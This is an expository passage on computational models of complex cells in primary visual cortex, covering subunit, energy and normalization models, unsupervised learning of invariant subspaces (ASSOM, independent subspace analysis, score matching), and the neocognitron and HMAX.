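A simulation by Rust and colleagues suggests where the odd filters with strong edges come from. The researchers built an artificial complex cell from five quadrature pairs, identical except for position, and summed the squared outputs, giving the central pair the most weight. Spike-triggered covariance returned a set of filters much like those of the real cells, including the odd ones, instead of the ten original filters. Ordinary filters at neighbouring positions overlap, so an analysis restricted to perpendicular axes has to describe them through sums and differences.

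Lochmann and colleagues reversed the process. Any mixture of the recovered filters lies in the same subspace, so they searched it for mixtures concentrated around one position at a time. The search did not favour any frequency or phase, but the filters it found looked alike at every position. For the cell with eight filters, they obtained 47 localized excitatory ones. When they shifted these to a common centre, two patterns a quarter cycle apart accounted for 98% of their structure. These patterns formed a smaller version of the energy model's quadrature pair, and they called the result a localized energy model. Models that they fitted to the random-bar responses also predicted the F1/F0 ratios of 51 cells for drifting gratings, with a correlation of 0.9.

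The repetition can also be built into the model from the start. Vintch, Movshon and Simoncelli (2015), in *A Convolutional Subunit Model for Neuronal Responses in Macaque V1*, assume that a cell has one excitatory and one suppressive filter, each copied across the receptive field. The output of every copy passes through the same nonlinear function, and the cell takes a weighted sum of the results. This model needs far fewer parameters than one with a separate full-sized filter for every dimension of the subspace. They compared it with three other models on 52 cells from the earlier random-bar experiments and on 38 newly recorded macaque cells tested with random pixels. The table gives the average correlation between predicted firing rates and spike counts on data not used for fitting.

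| Model | Random bars, 52 cells | Random pixels, 38 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Single filter | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Energy model | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Filters from spike-triggered covariance | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Subunit model | 0.29 | 0.27 |

All the correlations are low because spike counts vary so much from trial to trial. For cells tested with the same pixel sequence 20 times, even the average of 19 trials predicted the remaining one imperfectly. The subunit model did 76% as well as that average, and the covariance model did 49% as well.

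The averages put the energy model at a slight disadvantage because they include simple cells, which by design it cannot describe. For one complex cell tested with bars, the energy model reached 0.41 and the subunit model 0.42. For another, tested with pixels, the energy model reached 0.28 and the subunit model 0.54. The energy model's poor average was not simply due to a lack of suppression, since Vintch and colleagues had given it a suppressive quadrature pair as well as an excitatory one.

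These experiments support squaring. When Vintch and colleagues replaced the fitted nonlinear functions with quadratic ones, overall performance did not change significantly. Rust and colleagues had found the same kind of rule by plotting the firing rate against the outputs of two squared filters at once. The combinations that produced equal rates lay on ellipses. An equally weighted sum of squares would produce circles, so the cells compute something like a projection norm that weights some directions more than others.

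If the rule were exactly a sum of squares, no amount of data could identify the subunits, because rotating the axes would leave the response unchanged (after rescaling them for any unequal weights). Identifying them requires a further assumption. Lochmann and colleagues prefer compact filters, and Vintch and colleagues assume the filters are shifted copies. Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, replace the square with an exponential, so a pattern that matches one subunit well excites the cell more than one that matches several moderately. The spike-triggering patterns then fall into loose clusters, one for each subunit. They developed the method mainly for the retina, but it also recovered plausible subunits from complex cells in macaques.

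### Suppression

The two-filter model's lack of suppression is a more serious omission than its missing excitatory filters, because adding more excitatory energy units cannot produce suppression. Among the cells with suppressive filters, Rust and colleagues found that the strongest suppression reduced the response to the best excitatory stimulus by 63% on average. In direction-selective cells, the suppressive filters mostly preferred motion in the opposite direction. This resembles the last stage of Adelson and Bergen's motion model, which subtracts leftward from rightward energy, but suppression in the macaque cells worked mainly by division, lowering the cell's sensitivity rather than subtracting a fixed amount.

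An experiment by Felsen and colleagues suggests that influences from outside the two filters also affect a complex cell's response. If a complex cell computes only an energy, two images with the same filter outputs must produce the same response. To test this, they made a random-looking partner for each of a series of natural images, matched in overall contrast and in the output of one or both of the cell's filters. In 14 complex cells, firing rose more steeply with the filter output for the natural images than for their partners. The effect remained significant in the four cells for which they had matched both filters at once. They found no such difference in 14 simple cells.

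To find the cause, Felsen and colleagues made images that kept either the phases or the power spectrum of the natural ones and randomized the other. Natural phases raised the cells' sensitivity, but a natural power spectrum did not raise it significantly. So complex cells that barely react to the phase of a single grating do react to how the phases of many gratings line up, as the phases do at an edge. Felsen and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their data cannot distinguish: natural images may cause less suppression, or the cells may have further excitatory filters that the analysis missed.

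The later study *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* used recordings from 166 neurons in two awake macaques viewing natural images and textures. A model with divisive normalization, which divides a cell's drive by the pooled output of other filters, predicted the responses better than a subunit model and closed about half the gap to the best available model.

The best predictors of this kind are deep neural networks. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, found that such networks predicted responses to natural images better than earlier models, which had done quite poorly. Researchers call a network trained to imitate particular neurons a digital twin, and use it to test far more images than they could show an animal. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature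 selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, made twins of macaque neurons, including 443 from the primary visual cortex, and ran 1.2 million photographs through them. In many neurons with a high resting firing rate, one kind of feature raised firing and a different kind lowered it below the resting rate.

An energy unit cannot behave like this. Every image perpendicular to its filters produces its lowest possible output, zero, so it has no particular least-preferred image. Karantzas and colleagues concentrated on neurons with graded responses, so their result doesn't describe every cell. They also caution that equalizing image contrast may not remove all effects of contrast on such nonlinear cells.

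### When only part of the receptive field is invariant

All the models so far assume that a cell tolerates shifts either across its whole receptive field or not at all. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 natural images to awake mice, recorded from thousands of neurons at a time, and trained a network overnight to serve as the neurons' digital twins. For each neuron, they computed the image that most excited its twin, then 20 more images that differed from each other as much as possible while each still produced at least 85% of the maximum response. The next day they showed these images to the same mice.

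The 20 images show which changes a neuron is insensitive to. For a simulated simple cell, they are nearly identical, and for a simulated energy unit, they are Gabor patterns with different phases. A few mouse neurons matched each of these types. But in many others, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while another could contain almost any section of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

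They tested the division with stimuli built from textures. When the texture varied across the whole receptive field, the response was only 31% of that to the 20 original images, compared with 86% when the fixed part was kept and the texture varied only in the other part. Blanking out the fixed part of a neuron's best image reduced the response to 74%, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33%. Neither eye movements nor the usual centre-surround arrangement of receptive fields explained the division.

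A single projection norm over the entire receptive field is wrong for such a neuron, because it discards the pattern in the fixed part as well as the position of the texture in the variable part. Ding and colleagues suspect that these cells help to find the borders of objects. In most of them the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, and nearly all the twins responded best to images with a boundary between two different gratings. The result about boundaries comes from the networks, not the animals, and nobody yet knows how common bipartite invariance is in cats or monkeys.

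### Two classes or a continuum?

Hubel and Wiesel sorted cells into simple and complex, and measured F1/F0 ratios do tend to form two clusters, but the clusters may not reflect two kinds of circuit. A neuron fires only when its membrane voltage exceeds a threshold, and a threshold can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose a grating drives a cell's voltage as 2 + cos φ. With a threshold of 0, the ratio is 0.5 and the cell counts as complex. With a threshold of 1, the same voltage gives a ratio of exactly 1. With a threshold of 2, only the peaks of that voltage exceed the threshold, so the ratio is 1.57 and the cell counts as simple.

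In 2002, Mechler and Ringach questioned the division of neurons into simple and complex cells. In 2004, Priebe and colleagues recorded inside cat neurons and reported that voltage modulation varies continuously. They attributed the two clusters in the spiking data to the spike threshold.

A threshold alone cannot explain these recordings, though. A cell that applies a threshold to one filter depends on only one direction in the space of images, wherever the threshold lies. The simple cells studied by Rust and colleagues depended on several, and the additional filters had the symmetrical, squared responses typical of complex cells. In that analysis, simple and complex cells differ in the weight of the squared filters relative to the ordinary one. Vintch and colleagues found another gradual difference. The more a cell behaved like a complex cell, the larger the area over which it tended to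 pool its subunits, relative to their size (with a correlation of 0.42). So the pooled inputs seem to vary by degrees, and the threshold then helps to sort the resulting firing patterns into two clusters.

Spikes alone cannot show which connections do the pooling. Ding and colleagues looked for them in an existing dataset that combines recordings from one mouse's visual cortex with an electron-microscope reconstruction of its wiring. They scored each neuron's invariance by how much its 20 images differed, and compared 706 connected pairs of neurons with pairs whose branches ran close together without forming a synapse. In the connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending one on average, against 0.14 in the unconnected pairs. Hubel and Wiesel's scheme predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is small, and the 706 pairs involve only 19 sending neurons.

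## Can subspaces with useful invariances be learned from images alone?

Two methods from the late 1990s learned phase-tolerant subspaces from images without hand-designed filters. Kohonen's adaptive-subspace map needs short runs of related images, such as one pattern at several positions, while independent subspace analysis needs only unrelated patches of still photographs. In both methods, the designer still decides in advance that a feature is a subspace of a certain size and that its value is a norm. Later studies relaxed some of these assumptions.

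### Kohonen's adaptive-subspace map

Kohonen's original self-organizing map is a grid of units that each store one vector. For every input, the unit with the closest vector wins, and the winner and its neighbours on the grid move their vectors towards the input. After many inputs, neighbouring units hold similar vectors. *Emergence of invariant-feature detectors in the adaptive-subspace self-organizing map* (Kohonen, 1996) replaced each unit's vector with a subspace.

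Training samples are grouped into episodes, each showing one pattern under some transformation, for example a patch of a photograph and several copies of it shifted by a few pixels. Every unit projects all the samples onto its subspace and adds up the energies of the projections, and the unit with the largest total wins the episode. Suppose three samples have energies of 9, 1 and 2 in one unit and 5, 5 and 5 in another. The second unit wins by 15 to 12, although the first captures one sample much better. The competition therefore favours subspaces that continue to capture a pattern as it moves.

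The winner and its neighbours then rotate their bases towards the samples. Nong, in *A principal components analysis self-organizing neural network model and computational experiment*, restates Kohonen's rule. For each sample x in turn, every basis vector b of a unit becomes

b + λh · x(xᵀb) / (‖x̂‖ ‖x‖),

where x̂ is the projection of x onto the unit's subspace. The learning rate λ shrinks during training. The neighbourhood function h is largest for the winner and falls off with distance on the grid.

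The update leaves directions in the subspace that are perpendicular to x̂ unchanged, because their inner product with x is zero. It adds λh times x/‖x‖ to the unit vector along x̂, which tilts the subspace towards the sample. For example, if the subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, the sample is (3, 4, 12) and λh = 0.1, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (0.623, 0.831, 0.092). The length of the sample's projection grows from 5 to 6.04, and the sample itself has length 13. If the sample already lies in the subspace, the subspace doesn't change. Dividing by ‖x̂‖ keeps the step from shrinking when the subspace captures little of the sample.

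After such a step the basis vectors are no longer exactly perpendicular or of length one, so the algorithm orthonormalizes them from time to time. It also shrinks each component of a basis vector slightly, in proportion to how much that component has just changed. This removes small spurious components.

The ASSOM updating rule, as written, multiplies each basis vector by a matrix that has more than a million entries for a 32-by-32 patch. *On the Basis Updating Rule of Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map (ASSOM)* shows that the change in the basis vector is a multiple of the sample. Computing the change that way makes the number of operations grow linearly with the number of pixels instead of quadratically.

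Kohonen derived the rule by minimizing the average fraction of each sample's energy that falls outside the subspace, weighted by h. If the neighbours are ignored, the best subspace for the episodes a unit wins is the one that principal component analysis would find in their samples after scaling each to length one, without subtracting the mean. The map is thus a set of local principal component analyses that compete for episodes.

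### Filters for shifts, rotations and zooms

When Kohonen trained the map on randomly displaced or moving patterns, its units developed wavelet-like and Gabor-like filters that tolerated shifts, although the algorithm specifies neither a wave nor a window. Rotating or zooming the pictures during training produced different kinds of filters. Kohonen, Kaski and Lappalainen (1997) report in *Self-Organized Formation of Various Invariant-Feature Filters in the Adaptive-Subspace SOM* that when the training data contain several transformations, different groups of units specialize in different ones.

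We can work out the ideal filters in each case. A plane is perfectly invariant only if the transformation moves each projection around a circle.

| Transformation | Ideal pair of filters | Effect on the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by s | cos ωx, sin ωx | turns by ωs |
| Rotation by β about the centre | f(r) cos mα, f(r) sin mα | turns by mβ |
| Zoom by a factor c | r⁻² cos(k log r), r⁻² sin(k log r) | turns by k log c |

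Here r is the distance from the centre, α is the angle around it and f is any profile. The filters for rotation look like the spokes of a wheel, and those for zooming look like rings that widen outwards. An episode contains only a limited range of shifts or turns, so learned filters need only approximate these forms over that range, as a Gabor pair does for shifts.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition by Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map (ASSOM)* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 1999) tested whether such maps are useful for recognizing digits. The researchers trained ten maps, one per digit, on 10,000 handwritten numerals stored as small black-and-white bitmaps. Each map reconstructs a new numeral from its subspaces, and the numeral gets the label of the map with the smallest error. With 64 units per map, the system labelled 99.3% of the training numerals correctly and over 97% of another 10,000.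 When it rejected the 10% of numerals for which the two best maps were hardest to tell apart, its error rate fell below 0.5%.

These results support using many small subspaces to describe a varied class, but they provide little evidence about learning invariance from transformed copies. Zhang and colleagues found Kohonen's rule computationally demanding and prone to instability, so they replaced it with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer. They also presented the numerals one at a time instead of in episodes. Any tolerance for slant or stroke width therefore came from the variety of handwriting in the training set.

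### Independent subspace analysis

Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, used no episodes. They extended independent component analysis (ICA), which describes a patch as a weighted sum of features and chooses features whose coefficients are as independent as possible. When applied to photographs, ICA produces filters that resemble simple cells. Their extension, independent subspace analysis (ISA), divides the coefficients into groups and requires independence only between groups. Within a group, the probability of a set of coefficients depends only on its norm.

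The first step is whitening, a linear change of coordinates that makes the coordinates of the patches uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. The filters v₁, …, v_n can then be orthonormal. For T whitened patches z₁, …, z_T, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σₜ Σₖ h( Σ_{i in group k} (vᵢᵀzₜ)² ) + T log |det V|.

The rows of the matrix V are the filters, and the function h determines how quickly the probability falls as a group's energy grows. If the filters are orthonormal, |det V| = 1, so the last term is zero.

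A simple choice for h is minus the square root. The log-likelihood is then minus the sum of all the norms, up to constants, so maximizing it means minimizing the average norm. Whitening fixes the average energy of a group of b filters at b, so the average norm can only shrink if the norms become sparse, close to zero for most patches and large for a few. With b = 4, for example, the norm could be 2 for every patch, which gives an average norm of 2. If it is instead 4 for a quarter of the patches and zero for the rest, the average energy is the same but the average norm is 1.

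Because the log-likelihood has a separate term for each group, the model treats the norms of different groups as independent. Fitting finds the subspaces whose norms are closest to independent in photographs, but doesn't guarantee that they are fully independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that even the components found by ICA remain dependent in photographs. They also found that dividing each patch by a measure of its contrast, a nonlinear step, made the components more nearly independent but less sparse.

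Inside a subspace, the model assumes that every direction is equally likely whatever the norm, so ISA, like spike-triggered covariance, identifies the subspaces but not their axes. (The same holds for block dictionaries for neural networks.)

### The subspaces that photographs produce

Hyvärinen and Hoyer took 16-by-16-pixel patches from random places in wildlife photographs, reduced them to 160 dimensions and fitted 40 subspaces of four dimensions each. The four filters in a subspace had almost the same orientation and frequency and similar positions, but very different phases. Each subspace thus resembled the quadrature pair in the energy model, but with four filters instead of two.

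For their textbook, Hyvärinen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, reduced to 256 dimensions and divided into 64 four-dimensional subspaces. When tested with gratings, the ten sparsest subspaces remained selective for orientation and frequency. Some were almost completely insensitive to phase, while others kept some preference. Across all the subspaces, filters in the same group had strongly correlated orientations, but the phase of one gave no information about the phase of another.

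Tolerance for shifts was more limited. Hyvärinen and Hoyer describe the subspaces as only somewhat invariant to shifts, and found that four-dimensional subspaces tolerated shifts much better than two-dimensional ones. This makes sense geometrically because four dimensions have room for two quadrature pairs side by side.

Phase tolerance alone is easy to get without learning, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out in a footnote. If n filters respond equally strongly to a moving grating but have random phases, the swings in their squared outputs partly cancel, and the total typically varies by about 1/√n of its mean in either direction, or 50% for four filters. Phase tolerance combined with sharp tuning for orientation and frequency is much harder to get by chance.

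ISA could have learned groups like the steerable filters, whose energy is invariant to orientation. On photographs, it almost always learned groups whose filters differ in phase, so their energy is invariant to phase instead. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that invariance to phase gives a better statistical model of natural images than invariance to orientation.

### Why still photographs are enough

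ISA works because of energy correlations. The outputs of two filters can be uncorrelated while their squares are positively correlated, so a strong output from one, positive or negative, makes a strong output from the other more likely.

To see why ISA groups such filters together, take two filters whose squared outputs are each 4 for a quarter of the patches and zero for the rest. The pair's average energy is always 2, but its average norm depends on whether the filters are active at the same time.

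| When the two filters are active | Energy of the pair | Average norm |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 4 for half the patches | 1.00 |
| Independently | 4 for 6/16 of the patches, 8 for 1/16 | 0.93 |
| Always together | 8 for a quarter of the patches | 0.71 |

The likelihood is highest when the average norm is lowest, so maximising it tends to put filters that are active together into one subspace. More generally, summing independent energies makes the total less sparse, by the central limit theorem, while summing energies that rise and fall together does not.

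Contrast is one source of energy correlations. Suppose the two outputs are d·u₁ and d·u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are independent with variance one, and d is a common factor that changes from patch to patch. The outputs are uncorrelated, but the covariance of their squares equals the variance of d². In a patch of blue sky, for example, d is close to zero, so every filter output is too. If u₁ and u₂ are also Gaussian, the joint distribution of the outputs depends only on their norm, as assumed in ISA.

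If the whole patch shared a single d, every pair of filters would have the same correlation, and there would be no reason to prefer one grouping over another. ISA instead gives each subspace its own d. When Hyvärinen and colleagues evened out the contrast of each patch, the energy correlations shrank but did not disappear.

A quadrature pair shows where a more specific correlation comes from. Let a pattern have amplitude A in a patch and a random phase φ, so that the outputs of the pair are A cos φ and A sin φ. Averaged over all phases, their product is zero. The covariance of their squares is

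E[A⁴]/8 − E[A²]²/4,

which is positive only if E[A⁴] is more than twice E[A²]². If every patch contained the pattern at the same amplitude, the covariance would be negative, since one filter's energy would be high whenever the other's was low. If only one patch in ten contains it, E[A⁴] is ten times E[A²]² and the covariance is clearly positive. So phase-invariant subspaces are learnable from stills because oriented structure is absent from most patches and strong in a few. When an edge does appear, it drives filters of its own orientation at several phases, but hardly affects filters at right angles to it.

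Hyvärinen and Hoyer's invariance comes from a different source than Kohonen's. Kohonen's map learns from episodes, which group together samples that are versions of the same thing. Hyvärinen and Hoyer emphasize that his shift invariance depended on taking successive patches from nearby places, whereas they took theirs from random places. They conclude that static images contain enough information to explain the properties of complex cells. This leaves open whether the brain, which constantly receives moving images, learns this way.

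Kohonen's method is also more flexible, because it can learn rotation or zooming as well if it is given episodes of pictures that rotate or zoom. ISA receives no episodes and finds whichever invariance best fits the energy correlations in the data.

### Overlapping groups

In ISA each filter belongs to one subspace. Hyvärinen and Hoyer also tried a version with overlapping groups, called topographic ICA. They arranged the filters on a grid that wraps around at its edges. They then applied the sparseness function to the energy of every 3-by-3 block, so each filter belonged to nine blocks.

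Neighbours on the grid came to have similar positions, orientations and frequencies but very different phases, so every block behaved much like a complex cell. DeAngelis and colleagues found a similar arrangement in their recordings, where nearby simple cells differed mostly in phase. In Kohonen's map, by contrast, each grid point holds a whole subspace, and neighbouring points hold similar subspaces.

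### Learning which filters to pool

The designer chooses the pooling in both ISA and topographic ICA. ISA learns the filters, but the number of filters per group, their equal weights and the squaring are fixed in advance. Such a fixed scheme may simply reproduce the energy model its designer had in mind.

Köster and Hyvärinen (2009), in *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, therefore learned the pooling weights as well. In their model the log-probability of a patch x is

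log p(x) = −Σₖ √( Σᵢ Vₖᵢ(wᵢᵀx)² + 1 ) − log Z.

The weight Vₖᵢ sets how strongly unit k pools filter i. ISA is the special case in which every filter has a weight of one in a single unit and zero in all the others. The constant Z, which makes the probabilities add up to one, depends on all the weights and has no known formula.

Score matching gets around this by fitting the slope of log p instead of its value, since a constant has no slope. With ψᵢ as the derivative of log p with respect to xᵢ, it minimizes the average over the data of

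Σᵢ (∂ψᵢ/∂xᵢ + ½ψᵢ²).

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance σ², ψ is −x/σ² and the average is −1/σ² + m/(2σ⁴), where m is the mean of x². The average is smallest at σ² = m, the correct estimate, and the calculation doesn't use Z.

Köster and Hyvärinen used 20,000 patches reduced to 120 dimensions, with 120 filters and 120 pooling units. More than 10,000 of the 14,400 possible connections ended up at or near zero. Each unit pooled a few filters with similar orientations and frequencies but different phases, so the kind of grouping that ISA imposes emerged without a fixed group size. Speech recordings gave similar results, but with smaller pools of as few as three filters.

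When the filters stayed fixed while the pooling weights were learned, even the upper tenth of the responses varied by 40% with phase. Learning both layers together removed almost all of this variation and had little effect on the tuning for orientation and frequency. The filters evidently adapt to being pooled. Köster and Hyvärinen note that Osindero, Welling and Hinton found little difference between the two procedures in a related model, so the effect may depend on the model's details.

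Two assumptions remained, the squaring and a rule that pooling weights can't be negative, and the results depended on them. Without that rule and with other nonlinear functions, one version produced units that in effect multiply two Gabor filters. Another produced units with one or a few strong positive inputs and many weak negative ones, perhaps a form of gain control. Köster and Hyvärinen saw no principled way to choose between the functions, and preferred the non-negative model mainly because it agrees with what physiologists have found. The normalization of the weights also made a difference. Fixing the sum of each unit's weights gave a uniform population, while fixing the sum of their squares split it into units with very small pools and units with larger ones. (Some other models learn the exponent that takes the place of the square.)

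### Replacing the square

Squaring is hard to justify biologically because a single neuron does not respond equally to a pattern and its negative. Hosoya and Hyvärinen (2016) explain in *Learning Visual Spatial Pooling by Strong PCA Dimension Reduction* why replacing the square in ISA with a one-sided function fails. If negative outputs count as zero, the easiest way to get sparse responses is to choose filters whose outputs are mostly negative, and such filters are meaningless.

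Their alternative uses only principal component analysis. They learned 192 Gabor-like filters with ICA, set the negative outputs to zero, computed the principal components of the results and kept the top 24. Mapping these back to the original 192 coordinates makes each model complex cell a weighted sum of simple cells. The top components describe coarse structure, such as a tendency towards one orientation over a broad region, and dropping the rest blurs together cells with similar orientations and nearby positions.

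All the resulting units had an F1/F0 ratio below 1, so they would count as complex cells, but few of the ratios were close to zero. When Hosoya and Hyvärinen used absolute values instead of one-sided outputs, the ratios fell almost to zero. Without a nonlinear step, the pooling disappeared.

A short calculation accounts for these three results. The outputs sᵢ from ICA are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so without a nonlinear step there are no top components to keep. A one-sided output is max(0, s) = (s + |s|)/2. If a patch and its negative are equally common, no output is correlated with the absolute value of any output, and the covariance matrix of the one-sided outputs is

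¼(I + C),

where C is the covariance matrix of the absolute values. Adding the identity matrix changes neither the eigenvectors nor their order. One-sided outputs and absolute values therefore lead to exactly the same pools, and the remaining sensitivity to phase comes from the inputs, which carry only one polarity each. So this method dispenses with squaring but still depends on filters being strongly active at the same time, much as ISA does.

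The designer no longer chooses the size of a subspace, but still chooses how many components to keep. Keeping fewer gives larger pools and weaker phase sensitivity, while the tuning for orientation and frequency barely changes.

### A learning rule for synapses

None of these methods resembles the way a synapse might learn. In *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (2021), Lian and colleagues object that ISA fixes the connections between simple and complex cells, and that Hosoya and Hyvärinen compute them with a procedure that matches no known form of synaptic change. Lian's group built a network of 100 simple and 100 complex cells with one-sided responses, where each synapse changes according to the activity of the two cells it joins.

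Their rule is a modified version of one that Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed. Apart from a small decay term and limits on the weights, the connection from a simple cell with activity x to a complex cell with activity r changes by an amount proportional to

x r (r − θ).

The threshold θ follows the recent average of r². An active connection therefore grows when the complex cell responds strongly relative to its recent history and shrinks when it responds weakly. If r has been around 2, θ is near 4, and the connections weaken until the responses fall, which keeps activity from growing without limit.

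On its own, the rule produced complex cells that tolerated changes in phase but were nearly identical, and 90 of the 100 simple cells had no substantial connection to any of them. Dividing each complex cell's response by the pooled activity of the whole population introduced enough competition to make the cells differ. When Lian and colleagues instead used sparse coding for the second stage, which imposes stronger competition, its cells responded to only a small range of phases, like simple cells.

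The network learned from sets of related images rather than unrelated stills. Its complex cells received the simple cells' activity averaged over 15 successive video frames, about 0.6 seconds, and randomly jittered copies of photographs worked similarly. Some averaging of this kind is useful because each simple cell responds to only one polarity. Two cells with the same filter but opposite polarity never fire at the same image, so a rule that joins cells active at the same moment would not directly connect them. As an edge moves, both cells fire within a short time and their averages rise together. Squaring the filter output avoids this problem because it gives both polarities the same response. The network therefore needs no built-in squaring, but like Kohonen's map, it relies on transformed copies of an image.

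Lian and colleagues compared the trained network with recordings from cat visual cortex. Some of the network's complex cells tolerated all phases, others tolerated only part of the range, and a few tolerated changes of orientation but not of phase. The recordings contain all three kinds. The distributions of orientation tuning in the network and the cats overlapped by 88.7%, and those of frequency tuning overlapped by 93.6% after rescaling. The distributions for phase overlapped by only 60.4%, because too many of the network's cells tolerated a range of about 150°.

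## How do the neocognitron and HMAX build invariance over many layers?

The neocognitron and HMAX are layered models of object recognition that alternate between two operations. They match a template at many positions, which makes their units selective, and then pool the matches from nearby positions, which makes the units tolerant of shifts. Each round uses more complex templates that cover more of the image, until a few units at the top respond to whole objects almost regardless of position. An energy unit performs only one round, and its tolerance ends at the edge of its window.

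### Why matching and pooling alternate

The letters T and L both consist of a horizontal bar and a vertical stem. Suppose one unit outputs the strongest response of any horizontal-bar filter in the image, and a second unit does the same for vertical bars. Both letters, and any other arrangement of the two strokes, then produce the same pair of responses. Summing squares instead of taking the maximum doesn't help, because it also discards the strokes' positions.

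A narrower first pool keeps the arrangement of the strokes. Suppose only the height of each stroke's centre matters. The bar is two rows above the middle of the stem in a T and two rows below it in an L. If the first pools tolerate a shift of one row either way, a second template for a bar two rows above a stem can match both parts of a T, but at most one part of an L at a time. Pooling copies of this template from every height then gives a detector for a T anywhere in the image. The detector also accepts a distorted T, with the bar anywhere from level with the middle of the stem to four rows above it.

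If the first pools tolerate shifts of two rows up or down, the template accepts a bar as low as two rows below the middle of the stem, so it also accepts the L. In general, pools that tolerate shifts of r rows either way allow the distance between two parts to be off by up to 2r rows. Early pools therefore have to be narrow, and pools can be wide only after the templates include the arrangement of the parts.

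A network could pool just once, without alternating layers, if it stored a complete T at every position. It would then need a full set of templates for every letter, and it would have little tolerance for a stretched T.

### The neocognitron

Fukushima (1980) extended Hubel and Wiesel's scheme of simple and complex cells to three successive stages in the neocognitron. His earlier network, the cognitron, had treated the same pattern at two positions as two different patterns. In the neocognitron, S-cells match templates and C-cells pool their outputs. The S-cells form planes, and all cells in a plane apply the same weights at different positions.

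An S-cell compares a weighted sum of its inputs, e = Σ a u, with a weighted norm of the same inputs, v = √(Σ c u²). The fixed weights c are largest at the centre of the cell's receptive field. The output is

r · max(0, (1 + e)/(1 + 2rbv/(1 + r)) − 1),

where b is the strength of inhibition and r controls how selective the cell is. Each learning step adds an amount proportional to cu to the weights a, and half that constant times v to b. Suppose that a cell has learned a single pattern so thoroughly that the 1s next to e and v no longer matter. The output then simplifies to

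max(0, (1 + r)s − r),

where s is the cosine of the angle between the input and the learned pattern, measured with the weights c. The cell therefore responds only if s exceeds r/(1 + r). Fukushima set r to 4 in the first stage and 1.5 in the later ones, which corresponds to cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, or angles of about 37° and 53°. The length of the input has cancelled out. An energy unit outputs a norm, but an S-cell uses one to remove the effect of contrast.

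A C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in a small area of one plane does. It computes a weighted sum of the S-cells' outputs, rather than an energy or a maximum. It then reduces the sum by an inhibitory signal and passes the result x through the function x/(0.5 + x). Doubling x from 1 to 2 raises the output only from 0.67 to 0.8, so a second active S-cell adds little. In a later review, Fukushima (2013) discusses this step as blurring. The blurred planes need fewer cells, and each plane shrinks from 16 by 16 S-cells in the first stage to a single C-cell in the last.

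The neocognitron learns without labels. When a pattern appears, S-cells that receive input from roughly the same place compete, and the one that responds most strongly strengthens its connections from the active inputs. All other cells in its plane copy the change, so a feature learned in one place can be detected everywhere. Each plane has at most one winner per pattern, and the competition discourages two planes from learning the same feature. Fukushima conceded that nobody knew whether real synapses change in this coordinated way.

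Fukushima illustrates the trained network with the letter A. First-stage cells detect its peak and the two junctions where the crossbar meets the sides. A second-stage S-cell responds if all three features appear in roughly the right arrangement, without irrelevant features such as loose line ends. Because each part has its own tolerance for shifts in position, a letter can still match the stored pattern when its top and bottom are displaced by different amounts.

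In his main simulation, Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4 at random positions, 20 times each. After training, each digit activated only its own C-cell in the last layer. Moving a digit did not change the response, and the network still recognized digits with moderate distortion or noise. It also learned to separate X, Y, T and Z, which share several strokes. With all ten digits, however, it worked only if Fukushima carefully tuned the parameters and the presentation of the patterns. He suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer didn't have enough memory for more. These tests demonstrate the principle on a handful of patterns but don't give an error rate.

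### HMAX

Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio proposed HMAX in 1999. Schneider and Riesenhuber (2002) describe it as a hierarchical model of position- and size-invariant object recognition in visual cortex. The model grew out of recordings from monkeys that had learned to recognize bent paperclips. Some neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the highest purely visual area, responded to one view of one paperclip. They kept responding when the paperclip moved or changed size, although the monkey had seen it at only one position and size during training.

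The basic version of HMAX has five layers of units:

| Layer | What its units compute |
|---|---|
| S1 | Absolute output of a small filter, at four orientations and many sizes |
| C1 | Maximum over S1 units of one orientation at nearby positions and different sizes |
| S2 | Match to a combination of two orientations at the same place |
| C2 | Maximum over units for the same feature at all positions |
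| View-tuned units | Match to the pattern of C2 responses that one view of an object produces |

HMAX takes the maximum of a pool's inputs, whereas the energy model sums their squares. Suppose an object gives two inputs the values 0.9 and 0.1, and a second object then raises the smaller one to 0.8. The sum of squares rises from 0.82 to 1.45, but the maximum stays at 0.9. A larger object also activates more inputs, which increases the sum but hardly affects the maximum. The maximum is therefore a better measure of how well the best-matching part of the image fits the template.

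Riesenhuber and Poggio tuned each of 21 units to one view of a different paperclip. They counted a unit as tolerant of a change if it still responded more strongly to its own paperclip than to any of 60 others. The table compares the units' average ranges of tolerance with those of the neurons, which were tested with fewer other objects. An octave is a doubling in size.

| Change | Model units | Neurons |
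|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.6° of visual angle | about 4° |
| Size | 2.1 octaves | about 2 octaves |
| Rotation in depth | 31° | 42° |

The neurons' rotation figure is probably too high for a single view, because the objects rocked by 15° either way during training. The agreement on position and size is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the designers built that tolerance into the pools. The agreement does still show that pooling leaves enough selectivity to tell similar paperclips apart.

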